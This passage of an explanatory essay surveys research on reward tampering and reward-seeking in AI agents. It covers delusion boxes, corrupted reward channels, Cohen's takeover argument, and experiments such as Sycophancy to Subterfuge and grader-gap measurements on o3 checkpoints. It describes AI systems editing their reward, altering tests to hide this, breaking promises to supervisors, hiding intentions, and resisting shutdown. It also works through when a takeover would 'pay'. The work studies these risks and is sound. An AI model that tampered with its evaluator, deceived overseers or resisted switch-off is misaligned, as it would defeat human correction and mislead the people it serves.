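The goal seeker can have a far lower threshold because its utility halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. If an honest route takes ten steps and the box could display the right observations in two, the agent uses the box once it thinks the probability that the box will work is above $2^{2-10}$, or 1 in 256.

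The prediction seeker uses the box because it would have to make many mistakes before it could predict the complicated real world. It makes fewer mistakes in discovering that it has a box, which it can then program to repeat itself.

The knowledge seeker gains nothing from doing this. It wrote the box's program, so the output tells it nothing about the world beyond the box. (Strictly, Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows how the world works, and expect the learning version to behave similarly.)

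The important difference between the knowledge seeker and the other three agents is that the other three can write high-scoring inputs for themselves. A short encyclopedia entry, *Delusion Box*, says the reward maximiser behaves as it does because its utility depends only on its inputs. This explanation is incomplete, because the knowledge seeker's utility also depends only on its history of inputs and actions. The reward maximiser needs to change only one number in each observation, so it can still observe the world. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace what they observe, so they can no longer observe the world. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, adds that only the reward maximiser is an exact counterpart of the rats that pressed a bar to stimulate their own brains, because the others have no reward signal.

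Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This is hard to accept, because such an agent could learn everything about a hotel and still have no reason to charge its guests correctly. Knowledge-seeking agents can also find shortcuts. In simulations that Aslanides (2016) describes in *AIXIJS*, two agents that sought unpredictable observations got stuck on a source of random noise and stopped exploring, though a third, which used a different measure of information, explored normally. Ring and Orseau's worlds are deterministic programs, so they contain no such noise.

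Aslanides also simulated a reward maximiser in a small maze. One tile dispensed rewards, and another would set all the agent's future rewards to the maximum. The agent, which planned six steps ahead, searched normally for the first tile until the second came within that range. It then went straight to the second tile and afterwards did nothing useful, because every action gave the same reward.

### A corrupted reward channel

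A better agent might treat its rewards as evidence about what people want, and avoid rewards that seem wrong instead of collecting them. It would have to recognise those rewards first, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines whether it could.

In their model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, but the agent receives only an observed reward $\hat R(s)$, which a *corruption function* $C_s$ computes from the true one:

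$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

The function can differ between states. In CoastRunners, it leaves the reward unchanged along most of the course but raises it in the lagoon. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. In that state, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1. The model covers both gaming and tampering, since each produces a high observed reward where the true reward is low.

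Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. If its sensor is working, the true reward is 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. If the sensor reverses every reward, the true reward is 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. The robot would observe the same numbers in both cases, so it would behave the same way. If it spends a fraction $f$ of its time in the shower, its average true reward is $f$ in the first case and $1-f$ in the second. However it divides its time, it loses at least half of what it could have earned in at least one of the cases.

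Everitt and colleagues prove the general version. They measure an agent by its *regret*, how much less true reward it earns than an agent that knew the truth from the start. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Like the example, the proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which good and bad change places but the observed rewards stay the same.

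A sensor that reverses everything is far-fetched, and Everitt and colleagues say their first result is unsurprising when any corruption is allowed. Their second result is more troubling because it holds under much more favourable assumptions. The agent can reach every state and stay there, most states are fairly good, and the agent knows that at most two are corrupt. Suppose ten states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the agent settles in the state with an observed reward of 1. If corruption has swapped the rewards of the top and bottom states, as it may have, the agent's true reward is 0.1, which is 0.9 less than it could get at every step for ever. An agent that maximises expected true reward can do just as badly as one that maximises observed reward, because visiting the states never reveals which of them are corrupt.

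This is a worst case. If corruption affected two of the ten states at random, the top-scoring state would usually be a good choice. The worst case matters because an agent searching for the highest observed reward is, in effect, also searching for states where the sensor reads too high.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward for being in the shower only while it is in the shower, with a wet sensor. If it could also learn about the shower from other places, such as from a person's description, it could compare the reports and avoid being misled by the sensor. If the reports from at most $q$ places are false, the majority report from more than $2q$ places is always right. This works well for a faulty sensor, but it fails when a person has misunderstood the shower, because they will describe it wrongly everywhere.

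### The message and what it refers to

The problem Everitt and colleagues describe arises when the evaluator is sometimes wrong. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a capable agent would tamper with the reward process even if the evaluator had always been right.

In the podcast episode Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The number is always correct. A camera reads it and sends it to the agent as reward. The agent has to work out what its reward depends on, and two hypotheses fit everything it has ever observed:

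- The *distal* model: the reward is the number on the box.
- The *proximal* model: the reward is the number that the camera sees.

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the camera sees the number the box displays, so no amount of ordinary experience can favour either model. The agent can find out which is right only by interfering, for example by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 written on it in front of the camera. Its reward will then be 1 whatever the box displays, as only the proximal model predicts.

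The designers could hold up the paper themselves during training and press a button to tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that this would refute only the simplest proximal model. A model in which the reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button would still fit all the data. Adding such exceptions might eventually make the proximal model so complicated that the agent discards it, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate this.

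The full argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It is not strongly biased against the proximal model from the start.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
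6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent tests the models and adopts the proximal one. The last two are about whether it could then take lasting control of the camera against human opposition. Cohen defends all six in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

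Critics of the assumption about hypotheses object that a trained agent might never consider its reward. A chess program, for example, can earn plenty of reward just by trying to win. Cohen accepts this for chess, but imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, each only 50 times. To do well, it must use its first few attempts at each game to find out what brings reward. His argument is convincing for an agent that receives rewards while it works and learns from them, but less so for a language model that receives none after training.

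The second assumption, rational planning, need not hold either. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that violates it, and agents that developers keep close to human behaviour may violate it by accident. Cohen doubts that developers would accept such limits on very capable agents unless they were trying to be safe, because it is hard to act competently without investigating what matters.

Chess also provides the best objection to the third assumption. "Reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer that simulates chess, and a memory cell that stores the result. An agent that has only encountered chessboards may never find the second hypothesis plausible. But an agent that repairs booking software already has to understand computers and files, so a hypothesis about the file that stores its score adds little complexity.

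The test might be impractical. A chess program could hardly run one by moving pawns, and an agent that cares only about its next few rewards would lose a large share of them by experimenting. An agent that has stopped learning can't use the result at all. Cohen replies that a test is impractical only if every version of it is, and that people are unlikely to foresee every version a brilliant agent might find. This seems right for agents that act freely in the world and keep learning.

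Cohen offers a counterexample to the assumption that an agent could gain lasting control of its reward. Developers could lock a short-sighted agent in a sealed room with its human operator until the task ends, which might allow a theoretical argument that the agent cannot interfere with its reward. Few developers would do this without a special reason. The assumption that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents is close to a definition of "sufficiently advanced", and the main objection is that no such agent may ever exist.

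Cohen estimates the odds that these assumptions fail, and describes the estimates as deliberately optimistic. Cohen gives a 40% chance that the assumption about planning fails in at least 40% of very advanced agents, and a 30% chance that the one about cheap tests fails in at least 30%. But Cohen gives only a 10% chance that every such agent will violate at least one assumption, supposing that at least ten groups run these agents without trying to make them violate one. After accounting for other routes to safety, such as laws and enforcement, Cohen estimates a 39% chance of catastrophe. These figures are personal judgements, and the total shouldn't carry much weight. The structure of the argument is more useful. It shows that an assumption can fail for most agents without making people safe, because one agent that satisfies all six might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

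### The bear and the fish

When an agent controls a camera, the danger comes from what it might do to keep that control. Cohen says in the podcast that an agent would act to raise its chance of full reward over the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. It could always use more energy to guard against remote threats, even a comet. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

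*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument using a bear. A trainer teaches a cub to do tricks by rewarding it with fish. The cub grows into a grizzly, realises that it can take the fish out of the trainer's hands, and no longer has a reason to do tricks. An AI's reward is a value in computer memory. Even if the AI never had a chance to tamper with that value during training, once it understands how computers and reinforcement learning work, it can infer that every past success ended with a high number in that memory. It could then expect to get maximum reward at every step by writing the number itself.

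They next argue that the agent would have to stop people who noticed the tampering from switching it off. It would also need electricity and spare parts indefinitely, which may require control over much of the economy. Until it had a workable plan for gaining that control, it would do best to hide its intentions and behave well. The prospect of tampering in the future would therefore give it reasons to deceive people and preserve itself now.

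Ring and Orseau (2011) derived a version of this step in a model where the environment can rewrite an agent's code. In their simplest case, the reward maximiser either keeps its original program or becomes a "simpleton" that sets the delusion box to show 0 forever. The original program can always get 1 from the box, so the agent gets full reward exactly when its code is intact, and maximising reward is the same as surviving. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) likewise argue that reinforcement learning gives AIXI-like agents an incentive to gain power so that they can intervene in their own reward.

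The incentives in all these arguments depend on the agent's alternatives. Suppose the hotel's agent earns 0.6 per step by working honestly and discounts later rewards at $\gamma = 0.99$. Honest work is then worth $0.6/0.01 = 60$. If the agent edits the log and does nothing else, it gets 1 per step until somebody notices and switches the agent off. This beats honest work only if the chance of detection is below about 0.7% per step. With any decent monitoring, the agent must either work honestly or disable the monitoring, as Bengio and colleagues say.

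Suppose an agent's attempt to take control of the reward process succeeds with probability $p$. Success brings a reward of 1 per step for ever, with a discounted value of 100, and failure brings nothing. The attempt is then worth $100p$. If honest work brings 0.6 per step, it is worth 60, so the attempt is better when $p$ exceeds 0.6. In general, $p$ must exceed the share of the maximum reward that honest work brings. An agent that earns 0.95 per step honestly would need more than a 95% chance of success.

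That calculation assumes that people keep an honest agent running forever. The next table adds a chance at each step that they switch it off even though it has done nothing wrong, for instance because a newer model replaces it. An agent that takes over successfully no longer faces that risk.

| Honest reward per step | Chance of being switched off per step | Success rate above which a takeover pays |
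|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 48% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 9% |

An agent that earns high rewards honestly can have a much stronger incentive to take over to avoid routine replacement than to get a higher score. This supports the link between reward and self-preservation, but only if the agent counts the rewards it would miss after being replaced as a loss.

The agent must also care about the distant future. Suppose a takeover is certain to succeed but needs 50 steps of preparation, during which the agent earns its usual 0.6 per step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the extra reward is worth about 24 to the agent today. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it is worth about 0.02, so even a slight loss of reward during preparation would make the plan unattractive. Short-sightedness is therefore good protection against a long campaign, though it did not prevent the agent from editing the log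 immediately. Other designs try to remove the incentive itself. This is possible in principle because whether tampering is useful to an agent depends on how the agent is built, as Everitt and colleagues show in their later work on reward tampering.

The bear analogy is weaker in two ways. A bear wants fish before training because it is hungry, and the trainer uses that hunger. A neural network has no appetite for numbers in memory, so training would have to create one. A bear also stops seeking fish when it is full, while the agent in the argument counts rewards over all future time and can always use more security.

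Bengio and colleagues call tampering the uniquely correct way for an agent to generalise from its past rewards, and it is correct as a prediction of what the memory will contain. But if nobody tampered during training, "do what people ask" predicted the rewards just as well, as Cohen's own example of the box and the camera shows. An agent that had learned to do what people ask, and did not separately care about the memory, would have no reason to run the experiment that distinguishes the two generalisations.

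The argument that tampering leads to self-protection therefore holds for an agent that plans for reward over a long period, expects people to interfere, and has a good enough chance of stopping them. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't guarantee that an agent meets these conditions.

### Tampering in practice

The evidence from real systems is much more modest. Africa and Ting tested their proof by letting two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, grade their own work. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. They were trained with REINFORCE for 500 rounds under three conditions. In the first, an external check supplied the reward. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect. In the third, the model's grade was its reward.

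The self-rewarding Llama model soon graded its own summaries at about 0.95, while their measured accuracy was about 0.05. With external rewards, its accuracy reached about 0.20. The gap between grades and accuracy was about 0.92 for summaries but only 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. The Mistral model also inflated its arithmetic grades, but it got about 75% of the answers right.

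Models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when grades had no effect, so only about 0.37 of the 0.92 came from linking grades to reward. Some of the other 0.55 may be due to the accuracy measure, which counts overlap with a reference summary and can give a low score to a good summary in different words.

These models also didn't have to discover a way to tamper, because the experimenters had made the reward one of the models' outputs. Training with REINFORCE would make high grades more likely whether or not a model represented the connection between grade and reward. The experiment is good evidence that developers shouldn't let a model set its own training reward, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would seek that power. An experiment by Denison and colleagues comes closer to testing that, and Bengio and colleagues cite it as evidence of weak tampering in a contrived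 setting.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such a hack counts as reward tampering only if the agents use it to interfere with their own evaluator.

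## Whether trained agents pursue reward

An agent that plans for reward has reasons to tamper with its evaluator. Designers can build such an agent on purpose, but most coding agents get their behaviour from a language model trained on scores, and that model doesn't necessarily pursue high scores. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it probably won't. This is the main objection to the premise that training selects behaviour for reward, or at least to the common inference from it that the trained agent will pursue reward.

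### Turner's objection

Training has strengthened the routines that Turner's rubbish-collecting robot uses to recognise and grasp rubbish. Suppose the robot later works out that a button delivers its rewards. Pressing the button would make the robot more likely to press it again. But training has never strengthened decisions made in order to be reinforced, so the robot has no particular reason to seek this.

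One reply is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, and an agent that wants reward should get the most. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had learned to pursue the right-hand end of the level, which had accompanied reward in training.

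A robot that cares about putting rubbish in the bin may even avoid pressing the button, because it can foresee that doing so would train it to care about the button instead, and that less rubbish would then reach the bin. Turner thinks most goals would give an intelligent agent a similar reason to avoid such training, and that people resist drugs partly for this reason.

Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward if the agent explores every option, including tampering. These proofs seem to contradict Turner, but a real robot that tried every action would, as Turner points out, soon destroy itself.

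The essay's claim is narrower than its title. A note added in 2023 limits it to methods like REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly without building a model of the world. Turner expects intelligent agents to value reward somewhat, but not as their main motive. Turner also concedes that broad training could favour thoughts about reward, because they help on every task, while only mazes reinforce a routine for solving mazes. This matters more for language models, which developers train on a huge variety of tasks, than for a rubbish-collecting robot.

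### Turner's revision

In 2025 Turner restated the position but withdrew one argument for it. Turner had reasoned that reward would have to become an agent's main goal early in training, when the agent wouldn't yet know what reward was. But a language model has read about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so it can think about reward in its first run, and training can reinforce that thought. It has also read many stories in which clever AIs chase reward, and may come to act like those AIs.

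Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward-driven agents more likely, but still holds that reward is not by definition what a trained agent aims at and that a reward function does not usually represent a goal. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a true reward optimiser unless it is set up to do so.

By its stated test, the prediction fails if a published experiment shows a trained system choosing to get a higher reward signal without doing the task, rather than do the task without getting a higher signal, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks. The behaviour must come from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward. The system must also try to influence the signal itself, for example by changing a stored score or deceiving whoever assigns it. Special-casing the hotel's tests would not count.

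Turner's criteria are a fair test of whether an agent wants the reward number. However, an agent could do whatever it believed its evaluator would score highly, however much this harmed its users, and still not meet the criteria if it never interfered with the score. Developers could therefore have a serious problem with reward-seeking even if Turner is right about reward optimisers.

### Planners that training produces

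Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objects that a simple training method can produce a sophisticated agent. In a game with two levers, where the left one usually gives a reward, REINFORCE trains a network with no memory to pull the left lever. If the levers then swap places, the network keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly changes its weights. This network fits Turner's description well.

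The same method can train a network that remembers its past rewards to play a game in which the levers occasionally swap. After a few losses, the trained network changes levers, even if its weights are frozen. This behavior is close to statistical inference. For example, if the better lever pays out 80% of the time, the worse one 20%, and they swap on 1% of turns, an ideal player who was sure the left lever was better would abandon it after four losses in a row. REINFORCE contains no model of the game, but the network it trained behaves as if it had one and used it to get reward.

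Like Turner, Gwern uses evolution as an example, but for the opposite purpose. Evolution does not plan, yet it produced people who plan to win at Go. The two points are compatible because evolution produced planners whose goals differ from genetic fitness.

The lever game shows that a policy trained by REINFORCE can pursue reward, but not that it would choose reward over its task, because in this game the two are the same. The policy also receives its rewards as input, which a language model usually doesn't. A coding agent would have to infer what its evaluator rewards from test files, instructions and whatever it has learned about its training.

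Steve Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, considers agents explicitly built to plan. Such an agent learns a model of the world and a set of desires, and chooses the plans it finds most desirable. A separate, much simpler process compares each reward with the reward predicted from those desires. When they differ, it adjusts the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about. The whole system is built to maximise reward, but the planner pursues its desires, which might be for finished repairs, happy guests or reward itself.

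One of Byrnes's reasons for doubting that reward will dominate is that the first desire to predict a reward tends to keep the credit. A simple version shows how this works. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the hotel's program really works and $x_2$ be 1 if it passes the tests, and otherwise let each be 0. The agent values a plan at $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and after a reward $r$ each weight changes by

$$\Delta w_i = \alpha\,(r - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2)\,x_i.$$

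If the agent has already learned to want working programs, then $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. An honest repair earns the predicted reward of 1, so the prediction error is zero and $w_2$ stays at 0. But if the agent special-cases the tests, it gets a reward of 1 where it predicted 0, and $w_2$ rises. The only weights that predict the reward correctly for both kinds of repair are $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$. If training keeps rewarding both, the agent's desire moves entirely from working programs to passing tests.

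In this model, the agent keeps its original desire unless the evaluator can be exploited. The desire that replaces it is for passing tests, not for a number in a log file. The agent would come to want the number itself only if it edited the log during training and the edit increased its reward. This fits Byrnes's conclusion that a robot trained with a reward button might or might not want to seize the button.

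### Exploits without any thought of reward

Even if Turner's objection is completely right, the risk of exploits remains. The argument that capable agents will exploit their evaluators assumes that training favours exploits, not that agents want reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests so that the testing software skips them. The model may do this whenever a test looks hard, without thinking about how its work is scored.

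Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that such habits are less dangerous than a desire for reward, because they involve less ambition and depend more on familiar circumstances. This seems right about the risk of catastrophe, though a hotel guest would pay the wrong price in either case. A habit should also be easier to fix. Developers could stop a model from skipping tests by penalising skipped tests, whereas an agent that wanted a high score would look for another way to get one.

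The two motives are difficult to tell apart from behaviour, because an agent with either one may submit the same files. Written reasoning helps only a little. Turner notes that a model writing about getting a higher reward might want reward for its own sake, want it as a means to something else, be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or be imitating what it has read about AIs.

One way to test whether a model pursues reward is to give it the chance to tamper with that reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained an early Claude model on a series of increasingly serious exploits, from flattering users' political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, which it had never been trained to change. The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials,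 and in 7 of these it also altered the tests to hide the change. A model without the earlier training never tampered in 100,000 trials.

Turner reads this experiment as support, because the model nearly always left its reward alone even though it could easily have changed it. But if the untrained model had tampered at the trained model's rate, about 1 in 730, it would have done so roughly 137 times. Training on minor exploits therefore made tampering more likely, though still rare. The model is also more than two years old, so its low rate is poor evidence about current models.

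### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, published in July 2026, tackles the problem more directly. It was written by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test, or a monitor in ordinary use. An agent that skips tests out of fixed habit is not seeking reward in this sense, because it would keep skipping them even if its beliefs about what the grader rewards changed.

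Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works badly as a way to change a model's beliefs, because the model may suspect a test. When GPT-5.5 was told that a grader preferred one coding style and users another, it sometimes reasoned that it should side with the users because that was what was being tested. The method also did not show a consistent rise in reward-seeking during o3's training.

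They therefore changed the model's beliefs by generating fictional articles, meeting transcripts and training manuals about what different parties preferred, and training the model to predict the text. The documents never described how AI models responded to these preferences, so the model couldn't simply imitate that behaviour.

If a model learns only that the grader likes a certain style and starts using it, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. In early trials, one model that researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. It read that EU law required a style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

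To avoid this, each experiment sets the grader against another party. One copy of the model learns that the grader, $G$, prefers feature $f$ and the developer, $D$, prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. The other copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of answers with feature $f$, the *grader gap* is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both the grader and its developer would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed its developer would have a negative gap.

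The researchers usually report the gap in *log-odds*, replacing each rate $R$ with $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts the same as one from 90% to about 93%. With raw rates, a model that already used a style nearly all the time could show only a small gap, however closely it followed the grader.

### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from a run that improved o3's capabilities before it had any safety training. They used three neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of the six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions, and tested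 them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader against each of the three other parties more strongly than earlier checkpoints did. The gaps among those three parties changed comparatively little. This is good evidence that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to anyone with a preference.

The average combines uneven results. The rise was clear on short Python problems but much less clear on a set of longer programming exercises. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably fell.

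A later checkpoint might also remember the documents better. It mentioned them more often in its reasoning, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only answers in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still rose, although this check left very few answers from the early checkpoint. The researchers also considered whether later checkpoints found the claims about users and leadership less believable. The late checkpoint rated documents about every party as slightly less realistic, with no obvious bias towards the grader.

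One transcript shows the behaviour unusually clearly. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often the behaviour occurs.

### A promise to a supervisor

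A model might reasonably let a grader choose its quotation marks, since the choice is harmless, but the honesty tests involve a more important conflict. In one test, a coding agent needs an editing tool to finish its work, but it gets the necessary permission only if it promises its supervisor never to use that tool. It can then finish only by breaking the promise.

One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

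| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise less often when the grader rewarded honesty, even though its leadership then wanted the task finished. A model pursuing only task completion would have broken it at similar rates in both conditions, and one following its leadership would have broken it more often when the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, about falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

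However, the belief that the grader rewarded finishing didn't make the late checkpoint dishonest, since it had broken the promise at about the same rate before reading any documents. The main effect came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which made the checkpoint behave honestly. This is encouraging if the grader really does reward honesty, but it would give a supervisor little reassurance if no grader did.

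### What the grader gap can and can't measure

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

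Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, supplied a more independent check with two models it had trained to reward hack on coding tasks. On one style choice, the average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. This matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b took to reward-seeking more readily. Since the documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, the larger gaps suggest that training on exploits can teach a more general deference to graders, though the small change in Kimi K2.5 suggests that the size of the effect varies.

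The method can't show that a model isn't seeking reward. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training many times before the beliefs reliably affected behaviour, so a small gap in a new model could mean that the beliefs had not taken hold. The measure is also relative, so a model that follows the grader over users and leadership might still follow some other authority over all three. The evidence for a rise comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks.

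The gap also can't show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake. A model might follow the grader because approval is its goal, or because approval is the best way to avoid retraining. Both goals would produce the same gap as long as a grader is present. The late checkpoint's behaviour doesn't refute Turner's prediction, because that would take an agent that tries to influence the reward signal itself. But it does show that training can make a model's honesty depend heavily on what it believes will be rewarded, which is the more practical worry.

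### Reasoning about the evaluator

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, found that *metagaming* also became more common in the model's reasoning during the o3 run. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story a task presents. For example, a model asked to keep an aircraft log might wonder whether a program will scan its answer for keywords. The increase occurred even in tasks where the model didn't reason at greater length.

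Metagaming differs from reward-seeking because a model can work out what its grader rewards and then ignore it. A model can also do what the grader rewards without writing about it, which makes the effect of later alignment training hard to interpret. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming in a test about falsifying logs fell from 54.9% of answers to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to leave its reasoning about the grader unwritten. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

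Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for an ability that develops before reward hacking becomes visible. They trained open models on programming problems whose tests had three known weaknesses. One weakness was that the tests would accept a program that returned an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. At intervals during training, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how the model might exploit the tests.

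The main model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, began to judge correctness at around training step 27, to predict the tests at step 47 and to explain exploits at step 103. Frequent reward hacking began only at about step 164. A combined score for all three abilities helped predict later hacking. Checkpoints that hacked in under 5% of attempts but had high scores were hacking in 37% of attempts 20 steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints that had started at 15% to 30% but had low scores.

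The model's reasoning about its exploits also changed. At step 40 it treated 82% of a fixed set of exploits as correct solutions. By step 200 it treated only 14% as correct and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. The early exploits may therefore have been closer to honest mistakes, which training rewarded until the model recognized that they were wrong.

Predicting an evaluator is different from wanting to please it, and one of the experiments separates the two. At step 180, when the model was hacking in about 40% of attempts, the researchers began using a complete set of tests to reward it. Hacking fell to 3%, but the model's score for understanding the evaluator hardly changed. When they brought the flawed tests back, frequent hacking returned within 22 steps. A model can therefore stop hacking after a developer repairs the evaluator and still know how to exploit the old flaws, so the disappearance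 of exploits doesn't show that the problem is solved.

### Reward-seekers and related motives

If training can produce an agent that pursues reward, it could also produce agents that pursue something close to it. An essay from Redwood Research calls both *fitness-seekers*, because they aim at reward or at something else that helps their behaviour survive training. The essay distinguishes several idealised kinds, though a real model would probably have a mixture of motives.

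The familiar kind of reward-seeking agent seeks high reward on the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. Another kind seeks a high return for its current action only. When a coding agent gets one undiscounted score at the end, every action has the same return, so the two kinds behave identically. If the evaluator also scores individual steps, they behave differently. The second kind might then take a shortcut that earns a high score now but causes problems for a later step, because it doesn't seek a high score on that step.

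A third kind seeks influence over how the AI behaves once people are using it. It would give up reward if a high score made developers suspicious. A fourth kind, the *schemer*, seeks that influence as a means to some other goal. All four could earn excellent scores in training, and any of them might show a large grader gap while graders decided what happened to it.

The differences matter if developers use one copy of a model to monitor another. A copy that pursues reward for its own episode gains nothing by protecting the other copy and may be rewarded for reporting it. A schemer might not report the other copy, because both pursue the same outcome.

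Redwood Research proposes an *honest test* to tell some of these motives apart. Developers would offer a model real control over its own training on an isolated computer, and describe the situation to it truthfully. The following table gives the expected responses of idealised agents that believe the offer.

| What the agent wants | Does it set its own reward to the maximum? |
|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode | Yes |
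| Return on the current action | Yes, if it pays off at once |
| Influence after training | No, because developers might not release it |
| Some further goal | No, for the same reason |

A test that makes a model an honest offer should catch a simple reward-seeker but miss more dangerous motives. The model also has good reason to doubt the offer, since developers could interrupt it and train against whatever it did. If they do that often enough, they may produce a model that declines every offer because it no longer believes any.

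## Drug use as an analogy

Redwood Research's honest test would offer a model direct control over its own reward. Drugs give people a cruder version of that control, because they can produce brain signals that normally accompany food, sex or success. Writers on AI often cite addiction to explain why an agent might pursue its reward and neglect its task. How much this analogy can explain depends on which parts of the brain correspond to which parts of the training process.

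### Matching the parts

The closest counterpart of an evaluator is the inherited circuitry that responds to things like sugar, sex and injury, and the signal it produces is the reward. Many addictive drugs increase dopamine. Experiments suggest that bursts of dopamine carry a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it predicted, although popular accounts often treat dopamine as the reward itself. *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) reviews recordings from the neurons that release dopamine. These neurons fire in a burst when an animal gets food it didn't expect, respond little or not at all to food it did expect, and slow down when expected food fails to arrive. In the REINFORCE rule, the nearest equivalent of the prediction error is $G-b$ rather than $G$.

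In the drug analogy, the intended goal could correspond to either of two things, and the choice changes what counts as an exploit. One is reproductive fitness, because reward circuitry evolved by helping animals leave descendants. The other is the person's own good, meaning what they want for themselves on reflection.

| | Goal is reproductive fitness | Goal is the person's own good |
|---|---|---|
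| Evaluator | Inherited reward circuitry | Inherited reward circuitry |
| Reward | The signal it produces | The signal it produces |
| Heroin addiction | Exploit | Exploit |
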